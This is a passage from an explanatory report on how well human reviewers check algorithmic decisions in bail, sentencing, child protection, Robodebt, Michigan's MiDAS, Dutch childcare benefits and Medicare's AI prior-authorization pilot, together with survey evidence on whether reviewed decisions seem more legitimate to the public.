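where *M* is the misconduct rate among released defendants. If *D* is positive, the judge's discretion made the decisions less accurate. The release rates have to match, because a judge who merely detained more people would see less misconduct without being any better at telling who was risky.

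The method depends on extending the line correctly. In this city many judges released nearly everyone below most cut-offs, so the researchers did not have to extend it far. They also got similar results when they drew the line in other ways.

### What bail judges' overrides did

The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. At the same release rates, judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Since 83% of defendants were released before trial, this amounts to about 750 more people who missed a hearing or were arrested again.

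About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random. The remaining 10% made fairer and more accurate decisions than the algorithm.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and records. A court that monitored only override rates could not have told the two groups apart. The groups were also similar in age, politics and experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

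The better judges differed from the worse ones in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the worse ones said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the worse judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they also detained more low-risk people for a time, without any detectable fall in misconduct.

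Letting only the best tenth of judges override the algorithm would be difficult because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify them, even with more than three years of data. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which extra facts are worth considering, such as a defendant's finances when setting money bail.

This is the strongest evidence that officials' overrides can do harm, partly because the law allowed these judges only one aim, which was to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Some judges may still have pursued other aims, although the results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants.

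### Randomising who gets the score

A randomised trial can avoid part of the measurement problem. Suppose a court gives the judge a risk score in 1,000 randomly chosen cases and withholds it in another 1,000. Nobody knows how many defendants in each group would offend if released, but the numbers should be about the same. If 70 defendants offend after release in the group without scores and 60 in the group with scores, the judge must have detained about ten more of the would-be offenders when the score was available. Comparing the numbers of released defendants who did not offend shows whether the judge also detained more people who would have behaved well.

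*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) reports early results from the first randomized controlled trial of a pretrial risk score. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but the evidence was only suggestive.

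A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, 2024), found that the score did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse. A large language model in the judge's place also did worse than the judge, although language models have improved greatly since the paper appeared.

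This result can be reconciled with the finding that most judges do worse than the algorithm, because the trial involved only one judge, who might have belonged to the best tenth. The two studies also compare people with machines differently. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so they did not penalise it for recommending detention too often. A court that followed a tool's actual recommendations would also adopt its cut-offs, which can be badly chosen even if the tool ranks defendants well.

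Risk scores may not influence judges very much. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, Dyevre (2026) concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Aims that the score leaves out

Sentencing is harder to study than bail because judges may legitimately pursue several aims. A judge might send a dangerous offender to a treatment programme because he is 19 and prison would ruin his prospects. If the offender reoffends, the decision counts as a mistake on a measure of reoffending, even though it may have been right.

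The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the use of risk scores in Virginia's courts. Judges changed some sentences in response to the scores, but introducing them did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. Judges often departed from the recommendations, partly to be lenient to young defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, but many judges also see youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, imprisonment would have fallen overall, but more young people would have gone to prison.

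Whether those overrides were good therefore depends on how much leniency young people deserve. An agency could settle this by telling judges how to weigh age, but it would then be deciding a question of punishment that the law had left to judges.

### Scores for reports of child abuse

The best evidence in favour of human judgment comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners see a risk score before deciding whether to send a social worker to a family. A technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some calls, and De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out the scores it should have shown in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Green acknowledges this kind of evaluation as an exception to his argument.

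Screeners were good at spotting families whose displayed score was too low, and were more likely to have them investigated. The investigations suggest the screeners were right. Social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was 11 to 15 out of 20 but should have been higher, compared with 21% of all families investigated after the tool was introduced.

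Investigations also became better targeted overall. The share that ended without the agency offering services or linking the family to an open case fell from 63% before the county introduced the tool to 56% afterwards. Something else that changed at the same time could explain the drop, and social workers' decisions are an imperfect measure of whether a child was in danger. But the wrong scores came from a fault, so they provide a test that agencies would rarely run on purpose.

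*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, they could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the agency was to place the child in foster care within two years. The score was based mainly on the family's history with the agency. Workers did not have to consult it, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

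To measure harm independently of the agency, Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state:

| Outcome per child | Without the score | Effect of the score | Probability of a result this large by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital visits with an injury | 0.17 | −21% | 6.8% |
| High-priority hospital visits | 0.54 | −13% | 11.2% |
| Combined index of harm | 0 (by definition) | −0.05 standard deviations | 4.6% |

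Injuries fell by about 34 hospital visits per 1,000 children, but the margin of error runs from about 71 fewer visits to three more. All six kinds of visit in the index fell, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The researchers had chosen the six kinds before the trial but had not decided how to combine them. The trial is also part of a research programme that one of the tool's developers helps to lead. The trial is good evidence that the score helped, but another county should repeat it before anyone relies on the 21% figure.

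The teams investigated about 30% of families whether or not the score was available, and having it did not make them more likely to visit families with high scores, so they were not simply following it. But they chose better when they had the score, since the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards.

The teams' discussion notes offer a possible explanation. Teams with the score wrote more about who had custody, other children in the home, and what had changed since earlier reports. The software had already summarised the family's history, which may have left them more time to think about the new allegation.

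### Whether the child-protection teams beat the machine

Grimon and Mills argue that people and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. They could not test this directly in the trial because state law requires investigations in some cases regardless of the score, so they estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

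The researchers assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm to children whom the teams investigated but the algorithm would have skipped, which favours the algorithm. For children whom the teams skipped but the algorithm would have investigated, they tried a range of assumptions about how much a visit helps. Under the assumptions they considered realistic, the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

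The evidence on fairness is somewhat clearer. Relying on the algorithm alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm. The score also seems to have helped the teams. They investigated low-risk Black children much more often than other low-risk children before they had it, but the gap nearly disappeared when they used it. Only about 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, though, so the size of that change is very uncertain.

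The Colorado result is therefore compatible with the bail study. The trial mainly shows that workers with a score do better than workers without one, while the bail study shows that most judges with a score do worse than the score alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found both patterns in their pooled experiments. An agency deciding whether to keep its reviewers needs to compare reviewers who have a score with the score alone, a difference the Colorado trial could only estimate.

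### Why some officials add more than others

The two workplaces were also very different:

| | Bail judges | Colorado teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | One judge | About five workers, unanimously |
| Information beyond the score | A written report, usually without hearing the defendant first | The new allegation, read aloud, and agency records |
| Time | Hearings mostly under five minutes | A quarter of discussions last at least 15 minutes |
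| What the tool provides | A score and a recommendation to release or detain | A score without a recommendation |
| Aims | Low misconduct among those released | Children's safety, within legal limits |

The extra information probably matters most. The Colorado tool had no access to the allegation that prompted the call. A family with a long history might get a high score even when the new report described no abuse, while a child with no history might get a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse. A worker who had heard the allegation could easily tell these cases apart. Bail judges also had some extra information, such as notes on mental illness, but only a minority used it well.

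In Colorado this division of work was partly deliberate. The agency limited the information the tool used, which reminded workers that their own knowledge still mattered. Including the allegation might have made the tool's score more accurate but left workers with less to contribute. Whether that would be a loss depends on how well the improved tool would perform alone.

Longer discussions may also have helped. Nearly all the measured benefit came from complicated cases, including those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes or described as uncertain. But complicated cases also leave more room for improvement, so this doesn't prove that longer discussions caused the benefit. Larger teams did not reduce harm detectably more, although their decisions were more equal in some respects.

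Feedback can mislead officials as well as teach them. A bail judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a violent crime, but never about a detained one who would have behaved well. The worse judges reacted to other defendants' crimes, which shows how this can distort decisions. Colorado's teams got different feedback on their past decisions, because agencies often receive repeated reports about the same family, and the average child in the trial had 2.2 reports. A new report can show a team that it missed something, but it may also come from a nervous teacher with little evidence.

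People who know a tool well may also use it better. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi on online workers, students and professionals. Every group predicted more accurately with the tool, but professionals generally did better than the others. In focus groups, professionals valued it for training and for checking difficult cases, but did not want it to decide alone. This was an experiment, so it does not show what RisCanvi's validators do at work.

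### Following the score for protection

Officials may follow a score because it protects them from blame, whether or not they believe it. Albright, an economist, compared bail cases with and without an algorithm's recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges take less of the blame for a released defendant's crime if the algorithm recommended release.

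Public scrutiny can push judges the other way. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants shortly before the vote, and returned to their usual practice soon after it. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detentions seem to have protected the judges more than the public.

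Changing a tool's recommendations tests how independently officials judge cases. In June 2017, a risk tool that American immigration officers used to decide whom to detain stopped recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that the tool then recommended detention much more often, but officers became only slightly more likely to override it. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who tried to release someone.

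Officers could still override the tool, at least on paper, and the people they saw had not suddenly become more dangerous. If review had worked as a check on the tool, overrides should have risen sharply after the change. They did not, which weakens the argument that officials will resist when a government quietly changes its software. Some officers may have agreed with the stricter policy, and others may have realized that their supervisors would reverse them. In either case, whoever controlled the tool could make detention more common without changing who signed the decisions.

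### Overriding a draft

All these studies concern scores or recommendations, which an official can visibly accept or reject. What counts as an override is less clear when generative AI writes a summary or a draft decision. A caseworker might correct a date or add a missing death threat. Both are edits, but only the second is likely to affect the outcome.

An agency could record which edits changed a fact relevant to the legal test and whether the final decision differed from the draft. To learn whether those changes helped, it would need a randomised comparison, as VA would for its claims tool, and a measure of harm that caseworkers do not control, as in Colorado.

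## Four public programmes and how their human review worked

A judge who makes a bad decision to override a score harms one defendant at a time, but a faulty programme can repeat the same mistake for hundreds of thousands of people before anybody stops it. Inquiries, courts and auditors have examined such programmes in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands. A newer programme, in American Medicare, is still running.

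### Robodebt in Australia

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payments fall as their earnings rise. From 2015, under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. Software spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated anything above the reported earnings as undeclared.

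Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the next six. Averaging the earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would calculate a debt for all 13 fortnights in which the person correctly reported earning nothing.

Before the scheme, an official looked into each mismatch and could ask the employer for payslips. The department dropped most of this work and wrote to the claimant instead. If the claimant did not reply, or no longer had payslips from years earlier, the software raised a debt based on the average. Staff had handled about 20,000 mismatches a year, while the automated scheme started processing as many as 20,000 a week.

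The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so an average could not prove a debt. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014. An official's signature on every averaged debt would not have made the debts lawful. The old check had protected people through the evidence it produced rather than the involvement of a person.

Claimants did succeed on appeal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging was not enough to establish a debt. The department did not challenge the ruling or apply it to anyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not cite the ruling. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case that Victoria Legal Aid had brought for Deanna Amato, a claimant.

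In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement and put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government repaid what it had collected and added A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Two mothers told the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In its 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and recommended a new legal framework for automated decisions.

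### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers' records and sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire when the two did not match. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could be found guilty of fraud by default. Many people never saw the questions because the agency sent the questionnaires to online accounts that claimants had stopped using once they found work. The penalty was four times the overpayment, plus interest, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

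Until August 2015 the agency let the software make many of these findings alone. In other cases an employee took some part. The agency later reviewed both groups, and Robert Charette reported the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018:

| | Software alone | Some human involvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share that were wrong | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number wrong | 34,200 | 9,900 |

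The 93% figure also cited for the automated findings comes from an earlier review of 22,427 of them, so 85% is the better figure to compare with 44%.

Few agencies have published such a direct comparison, and it favours having a person involved. If the automated findings had been wrong only 44% of the time, about 16,500 fewer people would have been wrongly labelled fraudsters. But the agency did not assign cases at random, and staff may have received more of the cases in which the claimant had answered, which are easier to judge. Human involvement was also a poor safeguard, since 44% of the findings were still wrong. Staff worked from the same mismatched records and questionnaires, and "some human involvement" could mean anything from a phone call to a click.

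Claimants' lawyers spotted the pattern, local journalists reported it, and the state's auditor general published critical audits in 2016. A federal lawsuit led the agency to review its old findings, and it refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to settle for $20 million that year. The agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone, and the legislature reduced the penalties.

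### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and settles the amount later. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official who checked a file got no information about why it had scored highly.

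Officials were therefore involved throughout, as were judges. The authority interpreted the law to mean that a parent who broke any condition had to repay the whole year's benefit. If a parent had received €12,000 but could not prove a €300 payment towards the cost of care, an official who examined the file thoroughly would have found the missing €300 and demanded the full €12,000, which was the correct decision by the authority's standard.

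The authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the agency that arranged their childcare. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families in one such group. The same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote a memo saying it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors did not act on the memo, which became public only in 2020.

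Appeals, which eventually exposed Robodebt, failed here for years. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount. Parliament had not changed the relevant words, so officials had had more discretion than they or the judges believed.

Eva González Pérez, who represented some of the parents as their lawyer, kept pursuing the case, as did the newspaper *Trouw*, the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of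 nationality.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The three older programmes took back money that people had already received. The American pilot is used to decide whether to pay for treatment, and it adds a check where there was rarely one before.

Medicare is the federal health insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled. Traditional Medicare rarely required *prior authorization*, an insurer's agreement in advance to pay for a treatment. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, began to require it for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), is due to run until the end of 2031. About 207,500 people in the six states used these services in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026).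 Most of them had treatment for pain, such as steroid injections in the spine.

In each state, a private technology company uses AI to help handle the requests. If a doctor does not ask in advance, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. Software can approve a request on its own, but a clinician must review every refusal. In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS promises that the company will typically answer within three days, or two if waiting would endanger the patient.

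The regional contractors that process Medicare claims have to follow the company's decision. In May 2026 GAO concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the pilot was voluntary for the companies and did not change the coverage rules. GAO replied that the pilot was not voluntary for the doctors, and that a new decision-maker paid in a new way could change who gets approved.

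### Backlogs and refusals

CMS was soon warning the companies it had hired. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group known as EFF, sued for the pilot's records, and in October 2026 the letters became public. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports on what CMS told four of the six companies between January and March:

| Company | What CMS raised | Company's reply |
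| --- | --- | --- |
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter (Arizona) | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said clinical review was unaffected |
| Virtix Health (Washington) | Decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of denials raised questions | None in the released records |
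| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Its online portal was still not working after an extension | None in the released records |

Most of these complaints are about decisions that arrived late or not at all. Requiring a clinician to review each refusal does not help a patient who is still waiting for a decision. In the records, EFF found a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days.

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested, and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. CMS did not delay the launch. For a time, Innovaccer may therefore have approved every request for patients in Ohio, although their doctors still had to file the paperwork and wait for an answer.

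In Washington the concern was also about denials. Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, and two companies together denied over 20,000. CMS later made Virtix submit a corrective action plan, but for missing the 72-hour deadline, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, which cites The Washington Post. If both figures describe the same requests, then of every 100, 38 were not approved at first and physicians approved 22 of those, or 58%. That share is far higher than the roughly 5% of scores that officials change in Spain's police and prison systems.

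The software may simply pass on anything it cannot approve, and some doctors probably supplied a missing document between the two stages, so we cannot conclude that it was mistaken 58% of the time. Still, the reviewing physicians were evidently not signing whatever reached them. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cautions that the figures cover one state for a short period.

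Private Medicare plans fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS office responsible for the pilot, said he expected a lower approval rate in the pilot at the outset. A lower rate might also mean that the pilot is working as intended, because CMS chose these 13 services in the belief that doctors were overusing them.

### What the companies are paid for

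The companies receive a share of the money that Medicare does not spend, up to 20% according to EFF, as quoted by Courthouse News. The regional contractors, by contrast, are paid for the cost of their reviews whatever they decide. CMS says several rules remove the incentive to refuse too many requests. Its auditors check decisions against Medicare's coverage criteria, and a company that is often wrong can lose its place in the pilot. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, at the company's expense. A company also gets nothing for a refusal that the patient overturns on appeal.

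The last rule is weaker than it sounds. On average, a wrong refusal earns the company

*s* × *P* × (1 − *q*)

where *P* is the price of the treatment, *s* is the company's share and *q* is the chance that an appeal succeeds. Suppose the treatment costs $1,000, the share is 20%, and patients overturn one wrong refusal in ten. The company then makes $180 on average, before its own costs. Losing the fee cannot push this figure below zero. To make wrong refusals unprofitable at that appeal rate, CMS would have to fine the company more than $1,800 for each one a patient overturned, which is nine times the fee.

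The other penalties may be modest. EFF found in CMS's reporting guide that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5–10%, which would lower the $180 to no less than $162. Expulsion from the pilot would deter companies much more, if they believe that CMS would do it.

Patients also can't appeal until a claim is denied, and nobody files a claim until after the treatment. When a request is refused, the doctor has to warn the patient that Medicare may not pay. A patient who then decides against a $1,000 injection has no claim to appeal and depends on the doctor to resubmit the request. GAO quotes CMS as saying that it calculates the companies' pay "from requests that did not result in a paid claim", which seems to include requests like this one.

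The clinician whose review is supposed to protect the patient works for a company that earns more when treatment is refused. DWP's and Michigan's employees had no such stake in the outcome. None of this proves that any clinician has refused a treatment for money.

### What happened to patients

Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, had for several years driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City each quarter for a spinal injection. When he arrived in February 2026, the clinic told him he now needed approval. He had to return about a month later, so one injection took ten hours of driving, according to Tahir (2026) in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*.

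The Washington State Hospital Association says patients there are waiting two to four times longer for procedures. In its April survey of 16 hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. Hospitals also said they had hired staff to handle the paperwork. The association opposes the pilot and the survey was small, but CMS's own letters about backlogs make long waits plausible. In Arizona, some doctors had approval and still did not get paid, because Medicare's payment system required a tracking number that often arrived days later.

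Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett measured the wider effect in a study that the medical journal *JAMA* published in October 2026. They compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country, before the launch and for six months after it. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* gives the results:

| Change relative to other states | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
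| --- | --- | --- |
| Steroid injections for back pain | −21% | −9% |
| Other services in the pilot | −21% | −18% |

Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, so the requirement itself was probably the cause. Levin-Scherz (2026) points out in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that, in the raw figures, injections fell by 7% in the pilot states while they rose by 14% elsewhere.

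Some of this fall must come from refusals and delays. Some may come from doctors who stopped asking, either because they knew the treatment would not qualify or because the forms were not worth the trouble. Even a clinician who reviews every refusal never sees those patients. The shrinking effect on injections could mean that doctors have learned what to write on the form. Barnett, a physician, wondered whether the extra work would be worth it for "relatively little change in who gets care".

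Neither the study nor the letters show whether patients lost care they needed, which Neprash calls the key question that the data cannot yet answer. The letters show that companies missed deadlines and that CMS doubted some of their denials, but they do not record any patient's outcome. Doctors in Ohio wrote on a CMS feedback form that patients were crying in pain while they waited, but these doctors chose to fill in the form, and their accounts concern delay more than final refusals. CMS could find out by having independent clinicians review random samples of refusals and of patients whose doctors never applied.

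The savings may also be smaller than the dispute suggests. KFF found that skin substitutes, which are used on chronic wounds, made up 83% of spending on the pilot's services in 2024. The main reason was their price. In January 2026 CMS cut what it pays for them nationwide, which required no review of individual cases, and it expects spending on them to fall by nearly 90%.

### The argument in Congress

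GAO's finding allowed senators to force a vote on repealing the pilot. On 16 July 2026 the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up the resolution. Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, describes the result as a defeat for Democrats who say WISeR delays care. But opposition is bipartisan. A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot. That bill stalled, and the temporary law that has funded the government since then expires on 11 December. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and their House healthcare task force wants to end WISeR.

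CMS has meanwhile postponed two of the planned services. It also announced an exemption, starting in July, for doctors whose requests succeed at least 90% of the time. The exemption would concentrate review on doctors with worse records and remove the companies' easiest approvals, so the companies' refusal rates could rise even if their judgment stayed the same.

### Which faults a reviewer could have fixed

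| Programme | Review before the refusal or debt | What a careful reviewer could do | What was beyond the reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | Little or none for most debts | Get payslips for the right fortnights | The policy of raising debts from averages |
| MiDAS | None for about two-thirds of findings | Ask whether a mismatch was deliberate | Treating silence as fraud |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Officials checked high-risk files | Notice hardship and report it | The all-or-nothing rule and the use of nationality |
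| WISeR | A clinician must review every refusal | Approve treatment that meets the criteria | Late letters and the companies' share of savings |

The lack of human review was the main fault in Michigan, where failing to reply was enough for a finding of fraud, and a large part of the fault in Australia. In the Netherlands, the rule itself caused the harm, and more reviewers would have applied it to more parents. WISeR's incentives are a different kind of fault because they can bias even a qualified reviewer who follows sensible rules. It is not yet known whether they have done so.

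People inside these programmes often knew about the problems early. Australian government lawyers had doubts before Robodebt began, Palmen wrote her memo more than two years before the Council of State changed course, and Innovaccer warned CMS before the launch. None of them could stop the programme, and a caseworker who sees the same problem in a single file has even less chance of doing so.

Corrections came slowly and mostly from outside, through appeals, courts, ombudsmen, auditors and journalists. More than two and a half years passed between Carney's ruling and the government's concession, and the department kept sending out debts in the meantime. Michigan stopped its automatic findings after about two years, but claimants waited until 2022 for a ruling that they could seek damages. CMS did warn its contractors in writing within weeks of the launch, but the public saw the warnings only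 because EFF sued to obtain them. In June 2026 members of Congress complained in a letter that CMS had still released no comprehensive data on the pilot (Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene, 2026).

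## Whether the public finds reviewed decisions more legitimate

Most people have to judge programmes such as WISeR without full data. They may know nothing about how an agency decides except its promise that a person reviews every refusal.

That promise may make people more willing to accept a decision, whether or not they should. A Robodebt letter could convince its recipient that they owed money when they did not, and an agency can decide a case correctly and lawfully without persuading anyone. Surveys measure only acceptance, so Stone and Mittelstadt refuse to treat it as proof of legitimacy. Acceptance still matters in practice. *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services* points to several AI projects that governments halted after launch because of public concern.

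### Having a say, a fair process and good results

Political scientists distinguish three kinds of legitimacy, and *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2022) applies them to government algorithms. *Input legitimacy* depends on who had a say, *throughput legitimacy* on how the process ran, and *output legitimacy* on how good the results are. A claimant could ask whether anyone like her had a say before DWP adopted its advances model, whether the employee considered her request fairly, and whether the model stops fraud without delaying honest people.

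Case review mainly concerns throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the decision-making process. It can add to output legitimacy if reviewers correct more decisions than they make worse, but it does little for input legitimacy because reviewers work with a system that other people chose.

Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, measured all three kinds of legitimacy. In the summer of 2022 they asked 1,205 people in Germany to read about choosing land for wind turbines. In one version a citizens' council proposed the sites, and in the other an AI system did. Officials had the final say in both. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI version 0.23 points lower for input legitimacy. They rated the fairness of the process, its likely results and the decision itself about the same in both versions. The estimates for these ratings are precise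 enough to make a gap of more than a fifth of a point unlikely.

The lower input rating could come from losing the council rather than from adding AI. But Starke and Lünich found a similar drop in an earlier experiment on the EU budget, in which the human version involved only politicians. When politicians passed a budget that AI had suggested, input legitimacy was 0.26 points lower than when they decided alone, again with no clear difference on the other measures. AI deciding alone scored lower than politicians on every measure.

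Final approval by a person therefore seems to preserve the public's opinion of the process and its results, but not their sense of having a say. Both experiments concerned policies rather than individual cases. The pattern fits three UK studies reported in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence*, in which respondents wanted AI to advise on public decisions, but with considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or experts.

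### What people would trade for a reviewer

People may like having a reviewer but care more about other things. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* by asking 2,143 people in the UK to choose between pairs of systems for processing permits. Each system had a random mix of features, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a system. The table gives the main results in percentage points.

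| Feature | Work visas | Parking permits by location | Parking permits by need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm is 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Cost of £100 per application instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |

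Accuracy and a right of appeal mattered much more than having an official make most of the decision, which had an effect clearly distinguishable from chance only for visas. Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 90% made people 8 percentage points more likely to choose a visa system. Having an official make most of the decision had about the same effect as a five-point increase in accuracy, and a right of appeal had slightly more effect than a ten-point increase. The researchers did not vary how long applicants would wait.

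Horvath and colleagues found little sign that people worry less about an algorithm's accuracy when an official makes most of the decision, as they should if they see the official as a safeguard. Involving an official also did not make up for the lack of an appeal.

The last column fits poorly with Binns's argument that individual need calls for human judgment. Councils in that scenario had wide discretion to award permits according to need and caring responsibilities, and respondents slightly preferred an official who made only a quarter of the decision. The evidence for that preference is weak, but people may have feared that officials with so much freedom would favour some applicants unfairly.

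None of these respondents had been refused a permit, and a refusal might change what they care about. Waldman and Martin's *Governing algorithmic decisions* reviews the earlier research on this. Tom Tyler, who studies why people obey the law, found that people who lost out were still willing to comply if they thought the process was fair. Later studies of courts found that people who disagree with a ruling tend to see the court as less legitimate.

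The wind-power experiment also suggests that the outcome matters. Respondents who were one point more favourable to wind power rated the decision to expand it 0.88 points higher, allowing for their trust in AI and in politicians. They also rated the process about half a point higher. These are correlations, but both are much larger than any difference in ratings between the council and the AI system. If people judge a procedure partly by whether they like its result, adding a reviewer will do little to satisfy someone who has just lost a benefit.

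### Trust that a reviewer has not earned

Waldman and Martin found a larger effect of human involvement in an experiment with 294 American online workers. Each worker rated the legitimacy of 30 imaginary government decisions made by a computer program, on a scale from −100 to +100. The decisions ranged from which potholes to fix to which prisoners to release on parole. Each description gave an error rate between 10% and 50% and specified whether the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the decision, only notified citizens about the program, or done neither.

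Notice raised the rating by 23 points compared with having neither notice nor an overseer, and an overseer added another 11. Each increase of ten percentage points in the error rate lowered the rating by 11 points, so one sentence about an overseer offset about ten more wrong decisions in every hundred. The overseer's advantage over notice was 19 points for decisions about parole and only 2 for decisions about potholes, which means the sentence reassured people most where a mistake would do the most harm.

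Respondents learned nothing about what the overseer did. Since the description mentioned errors first, they may reasonably have assumed that the organisation had hired someone to deal with them. But an agency could truthfully use the same description for an official who approves 400 files a day and changes none of them. Naomi Aoki's paper on another online experiment, listed in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*, refers in its title to "the importance of the assurance" that humans remain in the loop, an assurance an agency can give regardless of how carefully its reviewers work.

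If a rubber stamp gains as much public acceptance as a careful review, that trust is unearned, and an agency has less reason to pay for careful review. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by researchers who study such oversight, warns that even a purely symbolic human role can make people more comfortable with AI. Claimants who believe that an official has already checked a refusal may also be less likely to appeal, and appeals helped to expose Robodebt.

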